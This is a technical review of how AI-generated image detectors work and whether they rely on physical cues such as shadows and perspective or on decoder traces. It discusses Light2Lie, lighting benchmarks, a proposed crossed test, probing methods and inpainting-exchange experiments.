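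To test how well such crude differences identify generated images, the researchers gave a simple classifier only summary figures, such as the number and mean length of the line segments or the number of object-shadow pairs. It reached AUCs between 0.58 and 0.75. The full classifiers did much better, so they use more than these figures, but the test shows that the extractors pass on usable information that has nothing to do with a broken rule. The better performance doesn't prove that the remaining information is geometric, since the arrangement of furniture or the typical shape of a shadow mask could also help.

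Preselecting the images does not close this gap either, because it removes only the evidence that one ResNet-50 learned to use. A generated image can fool that network and still contain traces that affect a line detector. Both the pixel classifier and the geometric classifiers transferred worst to DeepFloyd, which runs its diffusion on pixels, while Kandinsky, Stable Diffusion XL and PixArt-α work on latent codes. This could mean that some of the geometric signal comes from the latent-code processing, or that DeepFloyd makes different geometric mistakes.

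Sarkar and colleagues' heat maps offer some support for their interpretation. The maps come from Grad-CAM, a method that marks the regions with the most influence on a score. In several pictures, it marked real errors, such as two chairs whose shadows imply different lights, or cars with shadows in different directions. But these are selected examples, and the captions describe some of the supposed errors as "difficult to check but plausible". The maps also don't show which property of a region mattered. A stricter test would run real photographs through an autoencoder, which leaves the scene's geometry almost unchanged, and check whether the three classifiers' scores change.

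The shadow classifier seems to use different information from the line and perspective classifiers. On Stable Diffusion XL images, the line and perspective classifiers tended to catch the same pictures, while the shadow classifier's results followed a different pattern. Only 2% to 3% of the generated images that the prequalifier could not confidently classify got past all three classifiers. This figure covers only generated images, so it doesn't show how many photographs a combined detector would wrongly flag.

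### Light2Lie, a detector with a reflection formula inside

A more direct way to make a detector use physics would be to build the physics into it. Kumari, Behrouzi and colleagues, in *Light2Lie* (2026), set out to do this with the physics of shiny surfaces. Their detector uses a formula from computer graphics that treats a surface as a mass of microscopic mirrors and computes the strength of its highlights:

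s = D · G · F / (N · V).

D describes how many of the tiny mirrors are tilted so as to send light to the viewer, G how much of that light gets past neighboring mirrors, and N · V how directly the surface faces the viewer. F is the share of light that each mirror reflects,

F = F₀ + (1 − F₀)(1 − H · V)⁵,

where H is the direction halfway between the light and the viewer. F₀, the base reflectance, is the share reflected when light arrives head-on. It is a property of the material: about 0.04 for glass or plastic, and above 0.9 for polished silver.

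The detector works as follows:

1. A pretrained network, EfficientNet-B7, converts the image into a grid of features.
2. A second network estimates F₀ from those features.
3. The software turns the features into a "height map", using their local randomness, the strength of their edges and their local variance. It treats this map as the relief of a surface and computes normals from its slopes.
4. It derives a roughness value from the same slopes, then constructs a light direction and a viewing direction from the roughness and the normals.
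5. It puts all of this into the formula for s.
6. A final classifier combines 128 numbers derived from the image features with 16 derived from the reflection values, and outputs the label.

Very little of this measures light. The height map describes texture in a network's features, so a printed pattern on a flat wall would produce hills and valleys in it. The light direction is derived from that map, so it need not match any light source in the scene.

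The most important step is the estimate of F₀. Kumari and colleagues trained the network that makes this estimate to output 0.04 for every real image and 0.96 for every generated one, reasoning that generated surfaces look smoother and more reflective. They did not train it on measured materials. A photograph of a silver spoon is therefore labelled with the F₀ of plastic, and a generated image of a wool sweater with that of a mirror. The F₀ estimate is thus the output of an ordinary real-or-generated classifier on a different scale.

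The F₀ network's output then affects the reflection score s through the formula. Suppose two images have identical geometry, with H · V = 0.8. The last term is tiny, because 0.2⁵ is 0.00032, so F is about 0.040 for the image that the F₀ network classifies as real and 0.960 for the other. The second image's s is 24 times as large only because the F₀ network's output differs. The reported scores differ in the same direction, mostly below 0.04 for real images and around 0.3 for generated ones.

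An ablation study, which switches off parts of a system to see what each contributes, fits this account. On faces from StyleGAN, an older generator, accuracy was:

| Parts in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image features only | 89.9% |
| F₀ only | 98.1% |
| Reflection score s only | 98.1% |
| Everything | 97.3% |

Kumari and colleagues take the strong results without image features as proof that the detector relies on physical characteristics. But F₀ and s have the same accuracy, 98.07%, so the roughness, normals and light directions added nothing measurable to F₀. F₀ also comes from the same image features as the first row, through a network trained on the same labels. The 89.9% may be too low, because the researchers got it by blanking one branch of a classifier trained with both. A more informative test would keep the formula but scramble the height map, or drop the formula and replace F₀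 with a plain fakeness score.

Light2Lie's other results look more like those of a texture detector than those of a detector that measures highlights. It did worst at separating real from generated news pictures, which Kumari and colleagues attribute partly to strong compression and downsampling. Those operations destroy fine texture but leave visible highlights in place. On images from DreamStudio, a service absent from the training data, its balanced accuracy works out to between 56% and 63%, depending on the type of picture. The existing detectors in the comparison also did poorly on these images, but a detector that relies on a law of optics should still work when the generator changes.

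### Generators of 2025 and 2026

DALL-E 2 is long out of date, and recent measurements suggest that generators have become much better at rendering light. The most precise measurements come from tasks where a model edits a real photograph, because the photograph provides a correct answer to compare against.

In *Shedding Light*, Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) used photographs of about 1,000 indoor scenes that each contained a gray ball, taken with a flash from 24 directions. They covered the ball with a flat gray disk and had 16 models paint a new ball in its place. Software estimated the light direction from the shading on the painted ball and compared it with the direction on the real one. The median error ranged from 11.4 degrees, for FLUX.1 Fill, to 34.8 degrees, for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Google's Nano Banana 2 did slightly worse than the best open models. The measurement may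 be off by as much as 9 degrees, so the best models' true errors could be quite small.

Newer models were not clearly better. FLUX.2, which succeeded the November 2024 model FLUX.1 Fill, had a median error of 15.8 degrees. Errors also varied with the direction of the light. Without the three worst models, the median error was about 12 degrees for light from the front and 42 degrees for light from above and behind. Giroux and colleagues suggest that developers train models to make pleasing pictures, and cite perception studies in which people began to notice lighting errors only at 30 to 40 degrees.

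Errors of this size are also hard to detect by calculation. In simulations by Kee and colleagues, it took 20 shadow constraints to detect even a 35-degree mismatch most of the time, and all 16 medians are below 35 degrees. An ordinary picture with a handful of usable shadows would therefore often pass the test even if the generator had put the light in the wrong place.

Another benchmark, *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* (Küchler, Feiden and colleagues, 2026), tests how well models change the light across a whole room. The researchers took about 1,000 pairs of indoor photographs, one with a lamp on and one with it off, and had six models switch the lamp. They divided each edited image by the original, pixel by pixel, to isolate the change in light, then compared it with the real change after correcting for exposure and lamp brightness. They call the best models "remarkably consistent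 with real-world physics", but when turning the lamp on, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 had nearly three times the error of Google's Nano Banana Pro (2.34 against 0.81, in units of the typical variation across the image). All six did worse in areas that got little of the lamp's light. These scores leave out the worst fifth of each model's images. In one picture, FLUX.2 Max switched off the lamp but left the staircase shadows that the lamp had cast, an error an analyst could use.

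Cast shadows have been measured more coarsely. In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, the editing model FLUX.1 Kontext added shadows to pictures that had none, and three people judged whether each new shadow fell in the correct direction out of three. It did in 85.9% of cases, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. When the model had to correct a shadow that pointed the wrong way, it succeeded in 83.2% of cases. The remaining 14% to 17% are an upper estimate of gross errors, since the judges did not always agree. This estimate leaves out errors within the correct third, which can still be many degrees.

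There is less evidence about vanishing points. Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki (2025), in *ControlVP*, built a tool that repairs them. A user marks where a building's edges should converge, and the model repaints the edges. The researchers tested it on street scenes with visible perspective errors, 250 from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 50 each from FLUX.1 and PixArt-α. Before repair, an automatic detector already found a vanishing point within 3 degrees of the correct one in 61%, 70% and 76% of these images, respectively. After repair, it did so in 73%, 77% and 89%.

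The researchers picked the images behind the first set of figures because they contained errors, so the range of 24% to 39% doesn't measure how common errors are in generated street scenes. The figures also show how easily an automatic measure overlooks a local error. If most of the lines in a street converge correctly, the detector finds the right vanishing point even though one building's lines miss it. Okumura and colleagues show similar errors from DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and the video generator Sora, but only as single examples.

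Ratings by eye cannot supply the missing evidence. *IMAGINE-E* (2025) had people score the perspective in pictures from six generators. It calls Stable Diffusion 3 the worst at matching real perspective in its text, but its table gives Ideogram 2.0 the lowest human score.

No published study appears to measure how often whole pictures from the commercial text-to-image generators of 2026 violate the shadow or vanishing-point rules. The editing benchmarks can't substitute for one, because a model that edits a photograph starts with a correct camera position and mostly correct light, whereas a text-to-image model has to produce a consistent scene from nothing. The text-to-image model might make more errors for that reason, or it might avoid them by generating mostly simple scenes with soft frontal light.

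### Why a detector may ignore errors that are there

A measurable error can be strong evidence that an image is generated, even if only a minority of generated images contain one. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful shadow test fails 30% of generated images and 1% of photographs, and that the photographs fail because someone missed a second lamp or marked a line badly. A failed test then multiplies the odds that an image is generated by 30. A passed test multiplies them by 0.70/0.99, or about 0.7, which hardly changes them. An analyst with one suspicious photograph could make good use of such a test, but a detector that has to label every image could not rely on it alone.

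A detector trained on pixels also gains little from learning the test. Training changes a network in proportion to how wrong its predictions still are. A common measure of error is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. This error is 0.69 for a coin-flip guess and 0.01 when p is 0.99. If generation traces already bring p to 0.99 on most training images, also using the shadows can barely reduce the error on those images. The prequalifier's AUC of 0.99 on indoor scenes shows that pixel evidence can be this strong.

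This is a reason to expect ordinary detectors to neglect physical errors, but it doesn't show what any particular detector does. Some networks may learn to detect shadow errors, especially where compression has weakened the traces. Even so, a detector could label all 25 of Farid's images of sunny sidewalks correctly without using the shadows.

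## How can a test separate physical evidence from generation traces?

Accuracy on ordinary test images can't show whether a detector relies on physical errors or on generation traces, because the two tend to occur together. Generated pictures contain traces and sometimes a wrong shadow, while most photographs contain neither. A crossed test breaks this link by preparing every scene in four versions:

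| | No generation trace | Generation trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Physics consistent** | Photograph | The photograph after an autoencoder round trip |
| **Physics violated** | The photograph with one shadow moved | The edited photograph after an autoencoder round trip |

The objects, camera position and colors are the same in every version, so any change in the detector's output must come from the shadow, the trace or a side effect of how the experimenter made them.

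### Making the four versions

The experimenter can move a shadow with ordinary cut-and-paste tools. A generative editor is unsuitable because it may process every pixel and so add generation traces to the version that should have none. Another option is to render the scene with graphics software and give one object the shadow from a second rendering with the lamp in a different place. All four versions then have to be renderings, or the difference between a rendering and a photograph would be mistaken for an effect of physics.

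The experimenter can add a trace without changing the scene by encoding the picture with a generator's autoencoder and immediately decoding it, as Nebioglu and colleagues did with real photographs. This reproduces only the decoder's trace, and denoising may leave others. Some detectors may also be insensitive to the decoder's trace. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (Willi, Mathys and Graber, 2026) describes earlier work in which encoding and decoding pictures misled networks trained from scratch but not detectors based on CLIP. The test should therefore include some ordinary generated pictures. If a detector catches those but has low fake rates in all four versions, it must rely on something that neither manipulation changes, such as a style of composition.

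All versions need the same resizing and JPEG settings, since differences in file format alone made DIRE misclassify images. The geometric tests for shadows and vanishing points provide a further check. The two consistent versions should pass and the two violated ones should fail, with or without the round trip.

### Computing the effects

The fake rates below are invented to show the calculation.

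| Version | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Violation only | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Trace only | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.93 | 0.88 |

A benchmark of untouched photographs and generated pictures with bad shadows would contain only the "neither" and "both" versions. The two detectors would perform similarly on it, with fake rates on the photographs and generated pictures of 0.02 and 0.93 for A, and 0.02 and 0.88 for B.

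The physics effect is the average change in the fake rate when the shadow becomes wrong, and the trace effect is the average change when the trace appears:

physics effect = ½ [(violation only − neither) + (both − trace only)]

trace effect = ½ [(trace only − neither) + (both − violation only)]

Detector A's labels depend almost entirely on the trace. Its physics effect is ½ [(0.05 − 0.02) + (0.93 − 0.90)] = 0.03, and its trace effect is ½ [(0.90 − 0.02) + (0.93 − 0.05)] = 0.88. Detector B's labels depend mostly on the shadow. Its physics effect is ½ [(0.80 − 0.02) + (0.88 − 0.10)] = 0.78, and its trace effect is ½ [(0.10 − 0.02) + (0.88 − 0.80)] = 0.08.

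In both cases the shadow matters equally with and without the trace. When it doesn't, there is an interaction:

interaction = (both − trace only) − (violation only − neither)

Suppose a detector C has fake rates of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90, in the order of the table. A wrong shadow raises its fake rate by 0.03 when there is no trace and by 0.80 when there is one, so the interaction is 0.77. The average physics effect of about 0.42 is misleading because C rarely labels an image AI-generated unless both kinds of evidence are present. A detector with rates of 0.02, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97 has an interaction of −0.71, which could mean that either kind of evidence is enough for it to label an image AI-generated.

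A negative interaction can also arise because a fake rate cannot exceed 1. Scores help distinguish these cases. For example, a detector might label an image AI-generated when its score is above zero, give a certain photograph a score of −4, and add 3 for a wrong shadow and 6 for a trace. The photograph would then score −1 with the wrong shadow, 2 with the trace and 5 with both. The wrong shadow never changes the label, so the detector appears to ignore shadows when only labels are compared, although a wrong shadow adds half as much to the score as the trace does.

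Detecting a small effect requires many scenes. With 100 scenes, the rise in A's fake rate from 0.02 to 0.05 when there is no trace could come from three pictures whose label changed from real to AI-generated. If three labels changed at random, all three would change in the same direction a quarter of the time.

### Cue-conflict images

The best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), tested whether convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition, identify objects by shape or by surface texture. The researchers first tested the networks on silhouettes and line drawings, which contain shape but little texture. The networks did badly, but perhaps only because they had never seen such pictures in training.

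The researchers therefore made images in which shape and texture matched different categories. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to produce images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They combined 160 object pictures with 48 textures to make 1,280 images in 16 categories. All four networks in the study had correctly classified every source picture on its own. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and the network ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. When the same architecture was trained on pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, it chose the shape 81% of the time, so the preference for texture was not a fixed property of the architecture.

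In the crossed test, the conflict images are a photograph with a trace and a picture with a wrong shadow but no trace. Later work on shape and texture has found several problems that could also affect a test of shadows and traces.

A test that sets physical evidence against generation traces may mislead if one cue is stronger than the other. In the repainted images, texture covered the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture fell in proportion as the background was faded to white. Similarly, testing a five-degree shadow error against a strong decoder trace would reveal little about which cue a detector generally prefers. A fairer test would use shadow errors of several sizes and would vary the strength of the trace by blending the decoded picture with the original.

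The conflict images were also hard to recognize. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people often disagreed about which texture an image contained. When convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, they identified the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. Kim and colleagues also object to reporting only the ratio of shape to texture recognition. A network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same 80% shape preference as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. The crossed test avoids this problem if the experimenter reports all four fake rates.

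Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the original conclusion. They note that the texture images also contained color and pieces of outline, and that the human participants answered by clicking on icons showing the objects' shapes. They removed one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture with a filter, but only 28% when they cut each picture into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the squares, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% after the same shuffling, and a ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that older networks depend mainly on local shape.

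That comparison has its own weakness, because the two manipulations differ in strength. By the paper's measurements, the filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. *3DB* (2021) provides other evidence that texture has a strong influence, from a test that used rendered three-dimensional objects instead of repainted photographs. Giving the objects animal-skin textures cut a network's accuracy by 90% to 95% on pictures it had previously classified correctly. Changing the texture can clearly change these networks' answers, but the 2018 percentages don't measure how much the networks depend on texture in ordinary photographs.

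### Why decodable information may go unused

Another approach is to look inside the detector for information about shadows, usually with a linear probe. This is a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a network's internal features while the network stays unchanged. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, used probes on photographs in which people had marked objects and their shadows. The probe took the difference between an object's features and a shadow's features and predicted whether the two belonged together. Its AUC was 0.949 on features from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and 0.958 on features from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3.

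These foundation models therefore contain information about which shadow belongs to which object. Matching shadows to objects is different from judging whether a shadow points the right way, and a probe might do the matching partly by using the fact that shadows usually touch the objects that cast them. The probe also received features from separate regions at the most useful layer, whereas a detector that gets one list of numbers for the whole picture may not receive the same information.

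Even if it does, its classifier may give that information almost no weight. Imagine a frozen-feature detector with only two features. Feature s is 1 if a shadow is wrong and −1 if it is right, and feature g is 1 if there is a generation trace and −1 if there is none. The detector's score is

0.1s + 4g.

A probe can recover s perfectly, yet correcting the shadow lowers the score by just 0.2, while removing the trace lowers it by 8. In a real frozen-feature detector with the score w·x + b, the effect of a wrong shadow on one matched pair is

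w · (x_violated − x_consistent),

which anyone with access to the features and weights can compute and average over many scenes.

Experiments on language models show that networks can contain information their task never required. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe still identified the tense of new sentences with about 83% accuracy for one network, where guessing would give 50%. It did no better on a network trained on sentences of mixed tense. Much of the information came from word representations pretrained on other text, and accuracy fell to about 61% when the networks started from random representations. Frozen-feature detectors are similar, since all their features come from training for another purpose.

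A high probe score may also reflect what the probe has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and training the same probe to predict it. The probe can succeed at this control task only by memorizing the assignments. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on the real task is much weaker evidence about the network's features.

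For shadows, a control task could assign "right" or "wrong" at random to each type of object. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to test whether a language model has already seen a benchmark. It adds a second control, the best classifier that can be built from superficial differences between the two sets of examples. For shadows, these differences might include darkness, size or edge sharpness.

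### Removing a property from the features

A better way to find out whether a network uses a property is to remove it and see whether the output changes. If a probe finds the property along a direction u of length one in the features, then

x′ = x − (u·x)u

removes everything along that direction. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, repeated this step, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe could recover the property. Because removing anything might do damage, they compared the result with removing the same number of random directions.

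Removing information about broad part-of-speech categories from the features of BERT, a language model that predicts words, cut its accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions cut it only to 89.7%. A probe could predict where phrases begin from BERT's features with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties in the experiment, probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property reduced BERT's accuracy.

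Removal can overstate or understate a property's importance. It can overstate it by also taking out something correlated with the property. If most pictures with wrong shadows in a probe's training data are generated, the probe may find the direction of the generation trace instead, and removing that direction would make shadows look important. Training the probe on equal numbers of all four versions of the crossed test avoids this mistake.

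Removal can also make a property look unimportant when it isn't. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), linear probes could no longer recover a measure of a galaxy's spatial extent after it was removed from one layer, but by the next processing step they could recover it almost as well as before, because the network had rebuilt it from other information. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, a property that linear probes no longer find may also still affect the decision because the network encodes it nonlinearly or has already used it in later computation. For a frozen-feature detector, the experimenter can remove the property just before the final weighted sum, where no later layers can rebuild it.

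### What heat maps leave out

Suppose a heat map for the generated bottle picture is brightest over the bottle's shadow. The detector may have responded to the shadow's direction, or to the decoder's trace, which could be easy to detect in a dark, smooth patch. The map would look the same in both cases.

Most maps are also coarse. Grad-CAM usually uses a network's last convolutional layer, which is a 7-by-7 grid in a ResNet-50 with a standard 224-pixel input. Each cell in that grid depends on a large part of the picture.

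The location of influential activity in a network can be a misleading guide to the information it carries. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches, to count black shapes. They gave it one picture with a square and a rectangle and another with only the same square. Then they copied the network's internal activity for the square's patch from the two-shape picture into the one-shape picture. Doing this in the middle layers changed the network's answer from one to two. A map of influence at those layers would have highlighted the square, although its patch was influential because it carried information about the rest of the picture.

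Physical errors are especially hard to show on a map because they involve relations between distant parts of a scene. A shadow is wrong only in relation to its object and to the light implied by the other shadows. A map might highlight all of these regions without showing whether the detector compared them. It can still help the experimenter choose where to intervene. The experimenter can correct the shadow in a highlighted region and, separately, replace the pixels there with decoded ones, then compare how much each change affects the detector's score.

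### Ways the crossed test can mislead

Editing a shadow leaves traces. A moved shadow may have a faint halo, a slight color shift or noise that doesn't match its surroundings, and the calculation would count a detector's response to any of these as a physics effect. An untouched photograph is therefore a poor comparison for an edited one. The experimenter should also cut out the shadow in the consistent version and put it back in the same place. *Where Did the Light Come From?* follows this principle by compositing correct and mirrored shadows onto the same background. The experimenter should edit both versions before the round trip, because decoding can smooth over a seam.

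Another control is to move a shadow along the rays from the light, as Kee and colleagues did with the toy robot's shadow, so that it still passes the geometric test. If a detector responds as strongly to this edit as to an edit of similar size that fails the test, its response doesn't depend on whether the shadow is consistent with the light's position.

Even carefully constructed violations may contain clues that a model can use. Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, trained a vision-language model to name physical errors in rendered scenes. They matched the size of the altered regions across construction methods to limit such clues, but the model's macro-F1 still dropped from 64.0% to 40.8% when the same kinds of errors came from a method absent from its training. A crossed test should also use at least two methods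 to construct its violations.

The correct label can also be unclear. A photograph with a shadow moved by hand is physically wrong, but no image generator made it. Detector B labels 80% of such pictures AI-generated, and all of those are false alarms if the label means that a generator produced the image. Detector A, which largely disregards shadows, does better on them. The physics effect measures what a detector relies on, not how good it is. The trace-only version is also hard to label, because a camera recorded the scene but a generator's decoder produced every pixel.

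Instructions to vision-language models can make this confusion worse. The instructions in *MIRAGE* (2025), a project on detecting generated images found online, count professionally edited photographs as real if they look natural, but also list wrong shadows as a sign of a fake. They don't specify how to label a clumsy manual edit. An experimenter should define the label in the question and ask about physical consistency separately.

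A physics effect near zero has at least two possible explanations. The detector's features may not encode the error, or they may encode it while the classifier gives it no weight. For a vision-language model, asking directly about the shadow helps distinguish them. If the model can't answer correctly, we should expect it not to use the shadow when judging whether an image is real or generated. For a frozen-feature detector, the experimenter can train a new linear classifier on the same features to separate right shadows from wrong ones, then test it on new scenes edited with a different method. If it succeeds, the information was available and the original classifier didn't use it. Failure is inconclusive, because a linear classifier can miss information that the features encode in a more complicated way.

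### Has anyone run the full test?

No published study appears to have run the full crossed test on detectors built on foundation models. The factorial experiment by Nebioglu and colleagues is the closest for real-or-generated verdicts, but it varies generated content, autoencoder processing and the seam between them, not physical consistency. *Where Did the Light Come From?* and the benchmark by Esfahani and colleagues vary physical consistency in matched scenes, but their task is judging the physics, and neither varies generation traces independently. Willi and colleagues study CLIP-based detectors directly, but they mainly correlate scores with visible qualities such as tidiness and polish, which does not establish what causes the scores.

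Combining these results can't replace the missing experiment, because they come from different models, images and questions. In particular, they can't show whether physical errors and generation traces interact. A detector might use a wrong shadow only when the traces are weak, for example after heavy compression. Testing this requires varying both the shadow and the traces in the same scenes.

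## Do detectors notice generated content or the processing around it?

Inpainting lets a user change one object in a photograph by marking the area and having a generative model repaint it. When a latent diffusion model does this, the encoder compresses the whole photograph, the denoiser generates new code for the marked area, and the decoder redraws the entire picture. The pixels outside the marked area therefore change too, although that part of the scene looks almost the same. In the edits Nebioglu and colleagues made, 43% of the total pixel change lay outside the marked area.

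A detector that labels such a picture AI-generated may therefore be responding to the new object or to the decoder's traces everywhere else. To separate the two, the researchers restored the original pixels everywhere outside the marked area, a step they call inpainting exchange. This keeps the generated object but removes the decoder's traces around it. A detector that relies on the object should give the picture the same label before and after the exchange.

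The experiment used 30,000 matched triplets, each consisting of a photograph, a standard inpainted version and an exchanged version. The photographs came from four collections, which include faces, streets and indoor scenes. Stable Diffusion 1.4, OpenJourney and Kandinsky 2.2 made the edits. Most edits were small, with a median of about 4% of the picture. The researchers saved all three versions as JPEGs with identical settings so that detectors could not tell them apart by file format.

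### What happened when the original background came back

The researchers tested 14 published detectors and two commercial services. The table shows how accurately seven of these systems told edited pictures from real photographs.

| System | Standard inpainting | Exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 0.942 | 0.554 |
| DDA | 0.976 | 0.584 |
| B-Free | 0.974 | 0.811 |
| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 0.914 | 0.548 |
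| Sightengine (commercial) | 0.926 | 0.555 |
| C2P-CLIP | 0.696 | 0.562 |
| UnivFD | 0.552 | 0.550 |

Corvi2023, a network trained on images from a latent diffusion model, caught 89% of the standard edits but only 11% of the exchanged ones. DDA and B-Free have training sets designed to remove misleading differences between real and generated images, yet DDA's detection rate fell almost as much. UnivFD, a frozen-feature detector built on CLIP, hardly changed, but it caught only 16% of the standard edits, so it had little accuracy to lose.

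Ordinary image damage had a much smaller effect. Hive Moderation's accuracy stayed above 0.88 when the researchers blurred the standard edits, added a spot of light to them or compressed them further. Some editing programs restore the original background automatically, so exchanged pictures also occur outside the laboratory.

### Separating the object, the background and the seam

Exchanged pictures differ from standard ones in another way: they have a seam where the generated patch meets the original photograph. The seam, or the unusual mixture of pixels, might have confused the detectors. Nebioglu and colleagues therefore made versions with different combinations of generated content, processed background and seam. These are Corvi2023's fake rates:

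| Version | Generated content | Processed background | Seam | Fake rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | no | no | no | 0.01 |
| Photograph after an autoencoder round trip | no | yes | no | 0.91 |
| Real foreground on processed background | no | yes | yes | 0.88 |
| Standard inpainting | yes | yes | no | 0.89 |
| Exchanged | yes | no | yes | 0.11 |
| RePaint, an inpainter that works directly on pixels | yes | no | no | 0.10 |

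The fake rate is high in every version with a processed background and low in every version without one. The round trip alone raises it, even though the picture contains no generated object. The seam can't explain the pattern, since two versions with a seam have rates of 0.88 and 0.11. Softening the seam also left Corvi2023's accuracy low, at 0.593.

The real photograph, the round trip, the standard edit and the exchanged picture form a two-by-two comparison of processing and generated content, although the exchanged picture also has a seam. The average effect of processing on the fake rate is ½ [(0.91 − 0.01) + (0.89 − 0.11)] = 0.84, and the average effect of generated content is ½ [(0.11 − 0.01) + (0.89 − 0.91)] = 0.04. The paper's table treats "real" as the correct answer for every version, but for the three versions with generated content, a low fake rate means the detector missed the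 edit.

Other detectors also labeled most round-tripped photographs fake. The rate was 94% for DDA, 68% for C2P-CLIP and 61% for SPAI, which analyzes frequency spectra. SPAI's rate is weaker evidence of a response to the round trip, because its accuracy and detection rate imply that it also flags about 42% of untouched photographs.

"Content" here means everything about the generated patch, including the object's shape, its texture and any shadow inside the marked area. The experiment therefore separates content from processing, but it doesn't separate physics from texture. A bad shadow inside the patch survives the exchange, so such shadows cannot explain why Corvi2023 flagged 89% of the standard edits. A detector that responds to the patch may be responding to traces left by generation rather than to what the patch depicts.

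Some detectors could use the evidence in a patch when given the patch alone, but that evidence had little effect on the label when the rest of the photograph was present. CLIP 10+, a detector built on CLIP features, had an accuracy of 0.874 on the patches from exchanged pictures but only 0.563 on the full pictures. For Corvi2023, the figures were 0.753 and 0.554.

### Why the decoder leaves a trace

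Nebioglu and colleagues attribute the trace to sensor noise that the latent code is too small to store. For a photograph x with code z, a decoder trained to minimize squared error does best by outputting E[x | z], the average of all photographs that could have produced that code.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 before noise, and the noise makes it 97 or 103 with equal probability. The code doesn't record which. If the decoder outputs 100, the squared error is always 9. If it outputs 103, the error is 0 half the time and 36 the other half, for an average of 18. The decoder therefore does best by outputting 100 every time, which removes the noise. In general,

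Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)].

The decoder's output keeps the first term but loses the second, which contains the variation that the code didn't store. The same equation applies to each spatial frequency, so the loss is greatest in the finest detail, where noise makes up much of the signal.

Measurements support the claim that the autoencoder is the source. Passing a photograph through the autoencoder alone reproduced 97% of the difference between the background's frequency spectrum in the photograph and in its standard inpainted version. Adding the denoiser accounted for less than two more percentage points. Across four inpainters, Corvi2023 did better the more the inpainter altered the background. Its accuracy on standard edits was 0.951 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 0.882 for FLUX.1 Fill, whose latent code stores more numbers per position, and 0.548 for RePaint, which leaves the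 background unchanged.

The noise theory is incomplete because real autoencoders also train on objectives that reward sharp, realistic detail, which can add fine structure. *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (Chen, Xi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced DDA, found that reconstructed photographs had more high-frequency content than the originals, probably because JPEG compression had already removed it from the originals. A detector called SAFE flagged 93% of these reconstructions. It flagged less than 1% on a test set where the researchers had replaced the reconstructions' finest detail with that of the original photographs.

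These findings are compatible if the autoencoder replaces a photograph's fine detail with its own, which may be weaker or stronger than the original depending on the photograph's history. The exchange experiment doesn't depend on the direction of the change. Nebioglu and colleagues also found that missing noise was only part of the signal. When they denoised the standard edits and added realistic artificial sensor noise, Corvi2023's accuracy fell only to 0.833.

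### Are small edits simply hard to detect?

An obvious objection is that half of the edits cover no more than 5% of the picture, and a detector might miss anything that small. But the generated patch is identical, pixel for pixel, in the standard and exchanged versions. If its size were the problem, detectors would miss both. The researchers compared B-Free's detection rates for edits of similar size:

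| Share of the picture edited | Standard inpainting | Exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 95% | 51% |
| 10% to 20% | 98% | 65% |
| 20% to 40% | 99.5% | 90% |
| More than 40% | 100% | 99% |

Restoring the background lowered B-Free's score by 44 percentage points on the smallest edits. Edit size matters once the background is restored, as the last column shows, but it can't explain the gap between the columns.

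B-Free detects 51% of the smallest exchanged edits and wrongly flags only about 2% of real photographs, so its balanced accuracy on these edits is about 0.75. Nebioglu and colleagues are therefore too harsh in describing the 51% as chance. B-Free evidently gets some information from the patch, probably because its training set, described in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024), already included inpainted pictures with the original background restored.

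B-Free still responds strongly to processing in another benchmark. In *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement*, Uluirmak and Kurban (2026) paired edited photographs with unedited controls that had gone through similar processing. At the threshold they chose, B-Free flagged 35% of untouched photographs but 94% of unedited photographs whose background had been through an autoencoder. When these autoencoder controls were compared with photographs in which a model had inserted or removed one object, B-Free's AUC was 0.113, meaning that the controls usually scored as more "generated" than the edited photographs.

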